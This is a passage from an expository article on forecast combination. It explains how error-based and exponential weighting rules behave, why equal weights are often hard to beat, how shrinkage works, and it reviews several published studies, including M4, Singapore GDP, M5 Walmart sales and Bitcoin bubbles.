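| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |
| The same, rescaled to sum to one: 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |
| The same, in a unit 100 times larger: 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |

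In the last row, exp(1/error) gives A about 70 billion times as much weight as B.

Using an error measure without units, such as sMAPE, does not solve the problem, because how strongly the rule favors the better model then depends on how predictable the series is. With sMAPE as a fraction, a model with an error of 1% gets nearly 9,000 times the weight of a model with an error of 1.1%. If the errors are 10% and 11%, the ratio of the weights is only 2.5, although the second model's error is again a tenth larger than the first's. The rule therefore comes close to picking a single model on easy series and averages more evenly on hard ones, with no obvious benefit.

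Standard exponential weights also depend on the units, but there the analyst can compensate by changing η.

Rescaling the errors to sum to one, as in the second row of the table, makes the weights independent of the units. But how strongly exp(1/error) favors models with smaller errors then depends on the number of models. With N models with similar errors, each rescaled error is close to 1/N, so its reciprocal is close to N. An error 1% larger lowers that reciprocal by about 0.01 × N, which lowers the weight by about N percent for small N. The rule therefore behaves roughly like 1/errorᴺ. For A, B and C, 1/error³ gives weights of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.16, close to the 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 in the table.

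Suppose one model's error is 10% below the average of all the models and another's is 10% above it. The ratio of their weights is:

| Number of models | Rescaled exp(1/error) | 1/error | 1/error² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 590 million | 1.2 | 1.5 |

An analyst who adds more models to the pool thus also makes the rule sharper, perhaps without noticing.

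### Fifty datasets

The rescaled rule did well in a much larger test. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 ways of combining the same 11 models on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series. The data include electricity use, road traffic, shop sales and air quality. Three of the models are statistical, five are neural networks trained on each dataset, two use gradient-boosted trees, and one, Chronos-Bolt, is pretrained.

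For each series, Bosch and colleagues kept the last stretch of data, equal in length to the forecast horizon, for the final test. They used the five stretches of the same length before it as validation windows. They refitted the models before each window, so the validation errors come from forecasts of data not used in fitting.

They took their three error-based rules, 1/error, 1/error² and exp(1/error), from Pawlikowski and Chorowska, but gave each model a single weight for a whole dataset, whereas the M4 entry had separate weights for every series. Of the three, exp(1/error) had the best average rank.

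The other methods in the comparison were:

- *Median combination:* the middle one of the 11 forecasts at each date. It had a better average rank than the equal average, so Bosch and colleagues used it as the baseline.
- *Greedy selection:* an equal average built up in 100 steps. Each step adds whichever model most reduces the combination's validation error, and the same model can enter many times.
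- *Learned linear weights:* the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise the combination's validation error.
- *Nonlinear combination:* gradient-boosted trees that take the models' forecasts as inputs.
- *Multi-layer stacking:* a combination of combinations. It trains 14 of them on the first four validation windows, uses greedy selection on the fifth window to weight them, and then retrains the 14 on all five.

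The table shows errors relative to the median combination. The first column uses MASE. The other two use an extension of MASE to probabilistic forecasts, which consist of nine quantiles (values that the outcome should stay below 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the time).

| Method | MASE | Probabilistic score | Probabilistic score, without the five strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median combination | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
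| Selected single model | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| exp(1/error) weights | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Greedy selection | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Learned linear weights | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear combination | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

On average, forecasts combined with exp(1/error) weights had a MASE 3.6% lower than the selected single model's and 1.1% lower than the median combination's. Learned linear weights lowered it by a further 1.4%. A likely reason is that they account for overlap between the models, which error-based rules ignore.

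More flexible combinations weren't always more accurate, since the nonlinear combination had a higher MASE than the median. Multi-layer stacking was the most accurate but added the most training time, typically more than seven minutes per dataset, compared with about one second for exp(1/error) weights and five seconds for learned linear weights.

The last column shows the results after Bosch and colleagues removed the five strongest models, including Chronos-Bolt. The selected single model's score worsened most. The score of exp(1/error) weights was 6% lower than the selected single model's, up from 4% with all 11 models, but the weights' advantage over the median shrank from 3.7% to 0.6%. Part of the change may come from the rule itself, which is much gentler with six models than with 11.

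These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between datasets. Among the eight methods in the main MASE comparison (the seven in the table plus a version of stacking that picks one of the 14 combinations), the selected single model was the most accurate on eight datasets, and exp(1/error) weights on only two. Compared with the weighted average, choosing one model reduced the error substantially on some datasets but increased it by more on others. The weighted average was seldom the most accurate method, but its errors were seldom very large.

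Bosch and colleagues also ran every model with only one random seed and tested each series on a single final stretch, so a difference of 1% could change on another run. They report no RMSE, so their results cover absolute error but not squared error.

### Singapore's GDP growth

*Opening the Black Box*, a doctoral thesis by Luca Attolico, compares reciprocal weights with standard exponential weights. Attolico estimated Singapore's GDP growth in 26 test quarters, from Q1 2017 to Q2 2023, using about 70 economic and social variables with data going back to 1990.

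Attolico started with nine models and dropped three using a statistical test that removes models whose errors are significantly larger than the others'. The six that remained were three regressions that shrink their coefficients (LASSO, ridge and elastic net), two that first compress the variables into a few components (principal component regression and partial least squares), and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a neural network with a memory. The test used errors from the same 26 quarters, so the choice of models already involved some hindsight.

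The reciprocal scheme weights each model by one divided by its RMSE so far. The exponential scheme bases its weights on cumulative squared errors. To avoid relying on one learning rate η, it runs several versions with different values and combines their forecasts with a second layer of exponential weights.

The table gives errors in percentage points of growth, with and without the four pandemic quarters of 2020.

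| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | RMSE without 2020 | MAE without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| GRU | 2.33 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Equal average | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| Reciprocal RMSE | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Exponential weights | 1.02 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.78 |

Over all 26 quarters, the exponential scheme's RMSE was 15% lower than the reciprocal scheme's and 21% lower than that of elastic net, the best single model in hindsight. (The thesis lists elastic net's RMSE as 1.009, which would be lower than every combination's, but its MSE of 1.669 implies 1.29.) With 2020 excluded, GRU had the lowest RMSE, about 8% below the exponential scheme's, although the exponential scheme still had a marginally lower MAE than GRU. The reciprocal scheme's RMSE was then slightly higher than the equal average's.

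Attolico tested the differences for significance only against three simple benchmarks: a random walk, a regression of growth on its last three values, and a standard factor model. All six models and all three combinations beat these benchmarks, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. Attolico did not test one weighting scheme against another, or a combination against elastic net.

More seriously, the weights appear to use information from the future. The formula for each quarter's weights includes the models' errors in that same quarter, which were unknown until the growth figure came out. The published weights fit this reading. In the first quarter, when no model had a past error, the reciprocal scheme's weights already range from 0.105 to 0.262. In the last quarter, the weights match the models' RMSEs over all 26 quarters, including that one.

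The effect is largest in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit the economy. From the first quarter to the second, the exponential weight fell from 0.49 to zero for GRU and from 0.34 to zero for LASSO. An analyst working in real time would have had to use the first-quarter weights, with 83% of the total on these two models.

The published weights and error totals imply that GRU and LASSO each missed growth in that quarter by roughly 9 to 10 percentage points. If both missed in the same direction, as seems likely when output collapses, the real-time exponential combination would have missed by more than 7 points. That quarter alone would have raised its RMSE over the 26 quarters to about 1.5, well above the 1.29 of the equal average and elastic net. The reciprocal-RMSE combination, with 39% of its weight on GRU and LASSO, would have missed by about half as much. So most of the exponential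 scheme's apparent advantage seems to come from hindsight.

The later weights show how the second layer can spread out weight that was concentrated on one model. In the third quarter of 2020, principal component regression had 99% of the exponential weight. A quarter later it had 57%, and each of the other five models had 8% or 9%. These weights are close to the 58% and 8% that would result from averaging equal weights with a 100% weight on principal component regression. The second layer had probably moved about half the weight to a version with a very small η, whose weights are almost equal.

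### How sharply to favour the leader

A rule that strongly favors the model with the smaller past errors makes sense only if the measured differences between models are mostly real. Suppose two models are equally accurate, have independent, normally distributed errors and get weights based on their MAEs. About one time in three, chance alone will make the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller exceed the factor in this table.

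| Errors per model | 1/error | 1/error² | 1/error¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as for series Q123 | 1.5 | 2.1 | about 60 |
| 26, as for Singapore by the last quarter | 1.2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 960, as in the smallest of the 50 datasets | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.5 |

The last column approximates exp(1/error) with 11 models and rescaled errors. Bosch and colleagues could use such a sharp rule because they averaged each model's error over many series and five validation windows. The number of errors per model ranged from 960, for a set of eight hourly electricity series, to 2.9 million, for the monthly M4 data. Errors at neighbouring dates tend to be similar, so the effective numbers are smaller, but still far larger than in the other two studies.

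With only eight errors per model, the weights from the same rule would mostly reflect luck. A squared reciprocal is easier to defend there, because it can nearly eliminate a very poor model like the historical mean while giving nearly equal weights to ETS and ARIMA, whose errors differ by less than 1%. When each series is short, pooling errors across similar series can justify sharper weights if the same models do well on most of them.

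A long record reduces the risk of giving too much weight to a model that was merely lucky, but the best model can still change. In Singapore, by the third quarter of 2019, after 11 quarters, GRU had 69% of the weight under the exponential scheme and 23% under the reciprocal scheme. GRU then had the largest errors of the six models in 2020.

Even with plenty of data, selecting a single model was less accurate than combining models with exp(1/error) weights. In the 50-dataset comparison, the selected model's MASE was 3.7% higher than that of the weighted combination, which was based on the same validation errors.

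## Why equal weights are hard to beat

Weights based on past errors often give worse forecasts on new data than the equal average does, even though they use information that the equal average ignores. Forecasting researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. It is most striking for the variance-minimising weights, which would be the best possible if the analyst did not have to estimate them from past errors.

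Stock and Watson (2004) encountered the puzzle when they forecast output growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average less accurate than a simple autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Combinations often beat the autoregression. The weights in the most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, depended least on the recent performance of each forecast.

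Elliott found a similar result with human forecasters. He took every group of three people in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had predicted real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters. For each group, he estimated the variance-minimising weights on the first two thirds of those quarters and tested them on the rest. Equal weights had a lower MSE than the estimated weights in 64% of the 9,015 groups.

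### The cost of a wrong weight

Give one forecaster weight w and another 1 − w. The combination's error is then

e_c = e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂)

Squaring this and averaging gives a quadratic in w, in which w² is multiplied by V, the average of (e₁ − e₂)². For unbiased forecasters, V is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Any such quadratic rises from its lowest point by V times the squared distance from that point. If w* is the best weight,

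MSE(w) = MSE(w*) + (w − w*)² × V

Suppose w* is 0.55. Equal weights miss it by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 × V to the mean squared error. An analyst who estimates w* from past errors might get 0.45 from one record and 0.65 from another. If the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average squared distance from w* is 0.01, so estimation adds 0.01 × V, four times as much as equal weights. Estimation is better than equal weights only if the standard deviation of the estimate is smaller than the distance between w* and one half.

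The best weight can be far from 0.5. For forecasters A and B with an error correlation of 0.6, the best weight on A is 0.76, which is 0.26 above the equal weight. An unbiased estimate of the best weight would therefore do better than equal weights if its standard deviation were below 0.26.

### Noise in the weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error. They support the explanation with a simulation and a second look at an earlier study by Stock and Watson. In one example from that study, they say the equal average's advantage is so small that it has "no practical significance".

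Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, although they are estimated from data and would differ in another sample. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the MSE rises by the weight's variance times V, as in the example above. If it isn't, the combination can be biased even when every forecaster is unbiased. This happens, for instance, if a forecaster tends to get more weight when its forecast is the higher of the two.

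Reciprocal-MSE weights are much less noisy than estimated variance-minimising weights, which equal the weights from a regression whose coefficients are constrained to sum to one. When two forecasters' errors are strongly correlated, their forecasts seldom differ by much. The regression has to estimate the weights from those small differences, so its estimates are imprecise. Reciprocal weights need only the ratio of the two MSEs, and a strong correlation makes that ratio more stable because a month that is hard to forecast raises both MSEs.

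For two equally accurate forecasters with normally distributed errors and a record of 30 errors each, the standard deviations of the weights are approximately:

| Error correlation | Reciprocal-MSE weight | Estimated variance-minimising weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The right weight is one half in every row, but at a correlation of 0.9, the regression estimate of it falls below 0 or above 1 about one time in five.

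Claeskens and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation that used 30 observations to set the weights and had a million repetitions. One forecast used the latest value of a series and the other used the value before it. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error for three of their settings.

| Worse forecaster's RMSE | Equal average | Reciprocal MSE | Estimated variance-minimising |
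|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the better one's | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 6% higher | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 51% higher | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

Reciprocal weights lost almost no accuracy when the forecasters were equally good, and they achieved most of the possible gain when one was much worse. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to leave out the covariances if one estimates weights at all.

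Forbidding negative weights also limits the damage. Zou and colleagues explain that requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one has the same effect as lowering the estimated covariances of any forecaster that would otherwise get a negative weight.

### How little there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights are not much better than equal ones. Elliott therefore asked how large the advantage could be if all forecasters are equally accurate, no two have negatively correlated errors, and none of the best weights is negative. With three forecasters, the equal average's MSE is at most 11% higher than the best combination's, and with four, at most 25% higher. The gap reaches these limits only if two of the forecasters have uncorrelated errors, and such pairs are hard to find. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the limit for three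 forecasters falls from 11% to under 5%.

Equal weights are optimal when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, so that each forecaster contributes equally to the overall error. For A, B and C with correlations of 0.5, the rows sum to 1.52, 2.00 and 2.52, so unequal weights would help. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the equal-sum condition the "Golden Criterion" and describe it as missing from the literature, but Elliott stated it in 2011.

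Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, compare the possible gain over equal weights with the error added by estimating the weights. With N forecasters and T past errors each, estimating the variance-minimising weights adds at least about (N − 1)/T of the best combination's MSE. They drew many sets of correlations at random, again for equally accurate forecasters, and the possible gain was under 5% in the vast majority. For seven forecasters and 100 past errors, the added error is 6%, which is larger than nearly all of the possible gains. With 200 past errors it is 3%, which is still larger than 90% of them.

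The assumption of equal accuracy fits the professional forecasters in the survey, whose error variances are similar. But it excludes pools with several very poor models, where error-based weights are most useful.

### How long a record has to be

If noise is the problem, more data should solve it. The puzzle would then be limited to short records, and we could infer little from it about how well weights perform with thousands of past errors. The formulas above show roughly how long a record must be for this to change. The table applies them to two unbiased forecasters with an error correlation of 0.6, assuming normally distributed errors that are independent over time and a relationship that never changes.

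| Worse forecaster's RMSE is higher by | Errors needed for reciprocal MSE to beat equal weights | For estimated variance-minimising weights to beat equal weights | For estimated variance-minimising weights to beat reciprocal MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 410 | 1,600 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 67 | 270 | 630 |
| 10% | 18 | 70 | 165 |
| 20% | 5 | 19 | 46 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the approximation is poor for very short records, but the order is clear. As the record grows, the most accurate choice changes from equal weights to reciprocal weights, and only much later to weights that use the correlations. With 100 past errors and a 10% difference in accuracy, reciprocal weights are still the most accurate of the three.

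With N forecasters, the variance-minimising weights need more than (N − 1)/g past errors per forecaster to beat equal weights, where g is the possible gain over equal weights as a share of the best combination's MSE. If the possible gain is 5%, the threshold is 40 errors per forecaster with three forecasters and 200 with eleven. If the possible gain is 1%, the threshold rises to 200 and 1,000.

The survey evidence is consistent with this. When Elliott and Liao repeated the comparison for groups of three with more than 40 shared quarters, the equal average won in only about half of them, down from 64%. Their data also cover more years, so the length of the record may not fully explain the drop. Bosch and colleagues had at least 960 errors per model, and their learned weights beat a simple combination.

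So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone combining quarterly economic forecasts may have only 40 errors per forecaster after ten years, so equal weights are a sensible default unless the forecasters clearly differ in accuracy. A retailer pooling errors across thousands of products may have enough to justify unequal weights within weeks, provided the same weights suit most products.

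Another way to deal with a short record is to learn the combining rule from other data. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network on simulated series that mix two standard statistical models. The network forecasts the mixture directly instead of fitting each model and then estimating weights. On real data, its accuracy was competitive with that of equal weights and sometimes better.

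### Shrinking the weights towards equality

An analyst doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Shrinkage mixes them:

shrunk weight = λ × (1/N) + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

Setting λ = 1 gives the equal average, and λ = 0 gives the original estimate. In the earlier example, where w* was 0.55 and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best λ is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. The shrunk weight then has a mean 0.04 away from w* and a standard deviation of 0.02, so it adds (0.0016 + 0.0004) × V = 0.002 × V to the expected squared error, compared with 0.0025 × V for equal weights and 0.01 × V for the original estimate. The best λ always does at least as well as either extreme, but it depends on w*, which is unknown.

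A poor choice of λ can be worse than no shrinkage. Elliott and Liao simulated seven equally accurate forecasters with 100 past errors each. Some were distinct, and the rest were near copies of one another that added nothing useful. The table gives the MSE on new data.

| Weights | Five distinct forecasters, two near copies | Two distinct forecasters, five near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, known only in a simulation | 1.200 | 1.500 |
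| Estimated variance-minimising | 1.278 | 1.596 |
| Equal | 1.261 | 1.715 |
| Reciprocal MSE | 1.263 | 1.715 |
| Shrunk towards equality | 1.254 | 1.689 |
| Best subset average | 1.260 | 1.528 |

With two near copies, shrinking the estimated weights towards equal weights beat both the equal average and the raw estimate. With five, equal weights were a bad target, and shrinking towards them lost most of the benefit of estimating the weights. Reciprocal weights did not help in either case because all the forecasters had the same MSE.

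The last row shows Elliott's compromise, which takes equal-weight averages of different subsets of the forecasters and keeps the average with the smallest past MSE. The method has to choose a subset but doesn't estimate weights. Across the 9,015 survey groups, it was the worst of the three methods in 12% of cases, the full equal average in 29%, and the estimated weights in 59%.

Feng and colleagues estimated variance-minimising weights in one period and then chose the λ that would have given the smallest MSE in a later one. They tested this on forecasts of how much more US shares would return than Treasury bills, using 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. At a horizon of one month, λ was usually close to one, so the method kept little of the estimated weights. Yet the mixture beat the historical average return as a forecast, reducing MSE by up to 5.4%, even in cases where equal weights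 and estimated weights each did worse than that average. At 12 and 24 months λ was lower, and versions of the estimated weights that corrected for bias or relied on more recent data did best. Extending the data to 2024 reduced the overall gains.

### Walmart sales with 21 days of errors

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, tested several of these approaches on a very short record. They used entries in the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. They combined the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 teams for 154 series, such as total sales by shop or department. They used days 1 to 21 to set the weights and days 22 to 28 to test the combined forecasts.

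The score is the root mean squared scaled error, which is to RMSE what MASE is to MAE:

RMSSE = RMSE in the test period / RMSE of one-step naive forecasts on the earlier data

The earlier data are the 1,941 days before the competition's forecasts began. An RMSSE of 0.35 means the RMSE was about a third of the naive forecast's RMSE on that earlier data.

Their own method, regularized ensemble forecasting, chooses weights that minimise the sum of two terms:

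Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − f̄)² + λ × (distance of the weights from a set of history-based weights)

where f̄ is the equal average of the current forecasts. The sum over experts penalises weight on anyone whose current forecast is far from the others, while the distance term pulls the weights towards those that past errors support. The target is therefore a set of history-based weights, whereas ordinary shrinkage aims at equality. Su and colleagues chose λ on days 15 to 21 and averaged six versions of the method. For the history-based weights they used common-correlation weights, which allow for a different error variance for each expert but assume the same correlation for every pair.

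| RMSSE | 5 experts | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.348 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Reciprocal error variance | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Common-correlation weights | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| Regression weights | 0.430 | 0.560 | 0.935 | 2.314 | 0.788 |
| "Best expert" | 0.381 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.390 | 0.387 |
| Regularized ensemble | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.345 |

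For each series, Su and colleagues selected the model with the best validation performance as the "best expert" and used its forecasts in the test week. The validation period was days 15 to 21, so they seem to have based each choice on seven errors per expert. With ten experts, the best expert's RMSSE was 12% higher than the equal average's. We can infer little from this about the best single model in hindsight, which the study doesn't report.

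Reciprocal weights beat the equal average at every pool size, but only by 0.2% to 1.7%. The gain was largest in the pool of 50, where the weaker teams left more error to correct. The regression weights, which could be negative and did not have to sum to one, failed worst with 20 experts, when there were almost as many coefficients to estimate as days in the record. The regularized ensemble's RMSSE was 2% to 6% lower than the equal average's, a statistically significant difference for every pool.

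Two features of the test affect how far these results generalize. The experts were chosen using the competition's leaderboard, which ranked teams on the same 28 days, including the test week. The teams also issued all 28 forecasts at once, so the weights were based on errors at shorter horizons than those in the test.

The same methods ranked differently on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where forecasters join and leave and the weights were based on a 16-quarter record. Su and colleagues forecast US GDP growth, the change in unemployment and inflation from 2000 to mid-2025. Reciprocal weights had a 4% lower RMSSE than the equal average for unemployment, but a slightly higher one for GDP and a 4% higher one for inflation. Across three history-based methods and three indicators, the equal average was more accurate in eight of the nine comparisons. The regularized ensemble beat the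 equal average on all three indicators, by 3% to 6%.

### Bitcoin bubbles with 2,085 days of errors

In *Forecasting Explosive Bubble Regimes in Bitcoin Time Series with Multi-Step Ensemble Learning*, Li, Zhong and Li (2026) had a record about a hundred times as long. They forecast the probability that a statistical test will classify Bitcoin's price as being in a bubble at least once over the next one, three or seven days. The outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the MSE is the average squared difference between the outcome and the forecast probability.

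Li and colleagues combined nine models, from logistic regression to neural networks. They set the weights using about 2,085 daily forecasts made between August 2017 and April 2023, then kept them fixed for a three-year test. As in the Nordic electricity study, their constrained least-squares weights minimise the combination's past MSE. The selected model in the table is the one with the lowest average monthly MSE before the test.

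| MSE in the test period | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.0128 | 0.0214 | 0.0362 |
| Reciprocal MSE | 0.0126 | 0.0210 | 0.0361 |
| Constrained least squares | 0.0125 | 0.0228 | 0.0344 |
| Selected single model | 0.0138 | 0.0208 | 0.0354 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 0.0131 | 0.0196 | 0.0311 |

Reciprocal weights again beat the equal average every time by a small margin, with an MSE 0.3% to 2% lower. Constrained least squares was less consistent. Its MSE was 2% lower than the equal average's at one day and 5% lower at seven days, but 7% higher at three days.

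The (N − 1)/T rule implies that estimating weights for nine models from 2,085 independent errors should reduce accuracy by only about 0.4%, so ordinary noise can't easily explain the three-day result. But the errors are far from independent, because bubble days come in runs and the whole weighting period contained just 13 separate bubbles. The test period had nine, all short, and bubble days were much rarer than in the weighting period. With so few events, Li and colleagues' significance test could not distinguish between the three combinations at any horizon.

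## When a single model wins

In the Bitcoin study, the best single model in hindsight beat all three combinations at two of the three horizons. A combination can lose to one model because that model is far more accurate than the rest, because poor forecasters keep too much weight, or because the past errors used to set the weights predict later errors poorly.

### One strong model among weaker ones

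Adding a weaker forecaster sometimes doesn't improve accuracy. By the correlation limits, if two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and one has an RMSE 12% higher than the other's, no combination with non-negative weights is more accurate than the better forecaster alone. Pawlikowski and Chorowska mostly used the naive forecast by itself for daily series in the M4 competition. The selected single model was the most accurate method on eight of Bosch and colleagues' 50 datasets.

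More often, the weaker forecasters could help but get too much weight. The gradient-boosted tree that Fracarolli and Riezler added to their intensive-care models had an MSE 1.7% to 11.1% lower than the strongest neural network's. The table compares the tree alone with two combinations of 15 models that include it.

| Database | Equal average, MSE | Reciprocal rank, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| UMM | +2.3% | −1.4% |
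| HiRID | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| MIMIC-III | +0.2% | −3.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.0% | −4.4% |
| eICU | −0.8% | −4.0% |

The equal average gives every model 7% of the weight, and it never beat the tree significantly. Weighting by reciprocal rank gives the most accurate model 30% and the least accurate 2%, and it beat the tree significantly on the three largest databases. Fracarolli and Riezler ranked the models separately for each measurement, which also helped. The tree was best for most laboratory values, but for medications its MSE was 2.4% to 9.6% higher than that of the best neural network.

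### Weights from fitting errors

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological patterns and surveillance-based forecasting of severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, forecast monthly cases of this tick-borne disease (SFTS) in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model, a random forest of 800 decision trees and an LSTM network to the 108 months from 2015 to 2023. They combined the models using reciprocal-RMSE weights calculated from the errors on those same months, and tested the forecasts on 2024 and 2025.

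| Forecast | RMSE on fitting data | Weight | Test RMSE | Test MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.98 | 0.373 | 15.31 | 9.70 |
| Random forest | 4.85 | 0.384 | 27.68 | 20.52 |
| LSTM | 7.66 | 0.243 | 31.61 | 22.13 |
| Combination | 4.94 | | 16.25 | 10.50 |

The combination's RMSE was 6% higher than ARIMA's, and its MAE was 8% higher. The random forest had the largest weight, but in the test its RMSE was 81% higher than ARIMA's.

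Shen and colleagues suspect that the forest overfitted. Each decision tree in the forest sorts the fitting months into groups with similar features, such as recent case counts, and forecasts the average of each group. When a tree forecasts a month it was fitted on, that month's own count is often part of the average, so the error looks smaller than it would for a new month. The ARIMA model has only two main coefficients, one for the link to the previous month and one for the yearly pattern, so it can't fit chance variation in the data nearly as closely.

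Weights based on fitting errors can differ greatly from those that errors on new data would justify. Suppose a simple model has an RMSE of 7 on the fitting data and 8 on new data, while a flexible one has 4 and 10. Reciprocal-RMSE weighting gives the flexible model 0.64 based on fitting errors, but only 0.44 based on errors on new data. Reciprocal-MSE weighting responds more strongly to differences in error, so the gap is larger, with weights of 0.75 and 0.39.

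In Jiangsu, a jump in cases probably also increased the forecast errors. The province averaged about 8 cases a month in the fitting period and 32 in the test period. A random forest averages counts from the fitting data, so it can't forecast a month higher than any in that data, and its forecasts were probably too low in the peak months. Held-out errors from the quieter years might not have shown the full extent of this weakness.

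Better weights might have beaten ARIMA. The published figures imply that the three models' test errors had an average correlation of only about 0.16. If every pair had this correlation, reciprocal-MSE weights based on the test errors would have been 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15. The combination's RMSE would then have been about 13.9, or 9% below ARIMA's, compared with about 16.9 for the equal average. Nobody could have known these weights in 2023, but the calculation suggests that the loss came from the choice of weights and that the two weaker models could still have improved the forecast.

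Shen and colleagues suggest using rolling-origin errors or a separate validation period in future, with equal weights as a benchmark.

### The best of 988 combinations

In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) report that combinations won, but they chose the winner after seeing the results. They forecast voltage disturbances, such as flicker and harmonics, at 27 sites on the German and Estonian transmission grids. For each of 716 weekly series, they fitted eight statistical models to 105 weeks of data and forecast the next 52.

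Eight models can form 247 pools of two or more. Domagk and colleagues combined each pool in four ways: the mean, the median, weights inversely proportional to each model's average sMAPE, and weights inversely proportional to its average rank. This made 988 combinations.

The most accurate single model was STL-ARIMA, which separates out the seasonal pattern, forecasts the rest with ARIMA and adds the pattern back. The most accurate combination was the median of STL-ARIMA, a version of it that uses exponential smoothing, a seasonal ARIMA model and the seasonal naive forecast. The MAE in the table is a percentage of the planning level, the limit that grid operators plan for.

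| Forecast | sMAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 20.88% | 4.62 |
| STL-ARIMA | 18.22% | 3.90 |
| Best pool, median | 17.68% | 3.79 |
| Best pool, reciprocal rank | 17.74% | 3.81 |
| Best pool, reciprocal sMAPE | 17.77% | 3.83 |

The winning combination did not use error-based weights. Both weighting rules performed almost as well, partly because their weights were nearly equal. In this pool, reciprocal-sMAPE weights ranged only from 0.23 to 0.26, and reciprocal-rank weights from 0.19 to 0.29.

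The median had a lower sMAPE than STL-ARIMA in 62% of comparisons, and where it won, the median improvement was about 4%. Averaged over all the series, its sMAPE was 3% lower. (Domagk and colleagues give 2.6%, which is the gap as a share of the seasonal naive forecast's error.)

In the other 38% of series, roughly 270, averaging in the other models either failed to improve the forecast or made it worse. Domagk and colleagues plot one of these cases but don't report how large the losses usually were, so the 4% covers only the series where the combination won. They conclude from a plot of the combination's and the single model's errors for every series that combining helps mainly by preventing the extreme misses a badly chosen single model can make.

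The best single model, STL-ARIMA, and the best combination were those with the lowest average sMAPE over the same 52 weeks used to compare them. The error-based weights were also calculated from those weeks. Choosing in hindsight favored the combination more, because it was the best of 988 candidates and STL-ARIMA was the best of eight. The hundredth-best combination had an sMAPE of 18.19%, barely lower than STL-ARIMA's, so most of the 988 were probably less accurate than STL-ARIMA.

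A fairer test is hard with three years of data. Setting aside another year for validation would leave 53 weeks for fitting, too few to tell a yearly pattern from a trend. But because the weights and the choice of pool were the same for all series, one could choose both using half the sites and test them on the other half.

### Removing weak forecasters before weighting

Reciprocal weights never reach zero, so an analyst may want to remove the worst forecasters first. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, call this step pooling and propose a rule, "forecast islands", that decides where to stop:

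1. Sort the forecasters from the smallest validation error to the largest.
2. Calculate how much the error increases from each forecaster to the next, counting the first increase as zero.
3. Add forecasters in order until an increase is unusually large. The threshold is the upper quartile of the increases so far, plus 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.
4. Give those that remain reciprocal weights.

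Suppose six forecasters have MSEs of 1.00, 1.10, 1.15, 1.30, 3.00 and 3.20. The increase of 1.70 from the fourth to the fifth exceeds the threshold, here 0.30, so the rule removes the last two. Otherwise, reciprocal-MSE weighting would give them 15% of the total weight. The rule needs a reasonably large pool. With the usual way of calculating quartiles, it always keeps the three forecasters with the lowest MSEs, so it couldn't have removed any from the Jiangsu combination.

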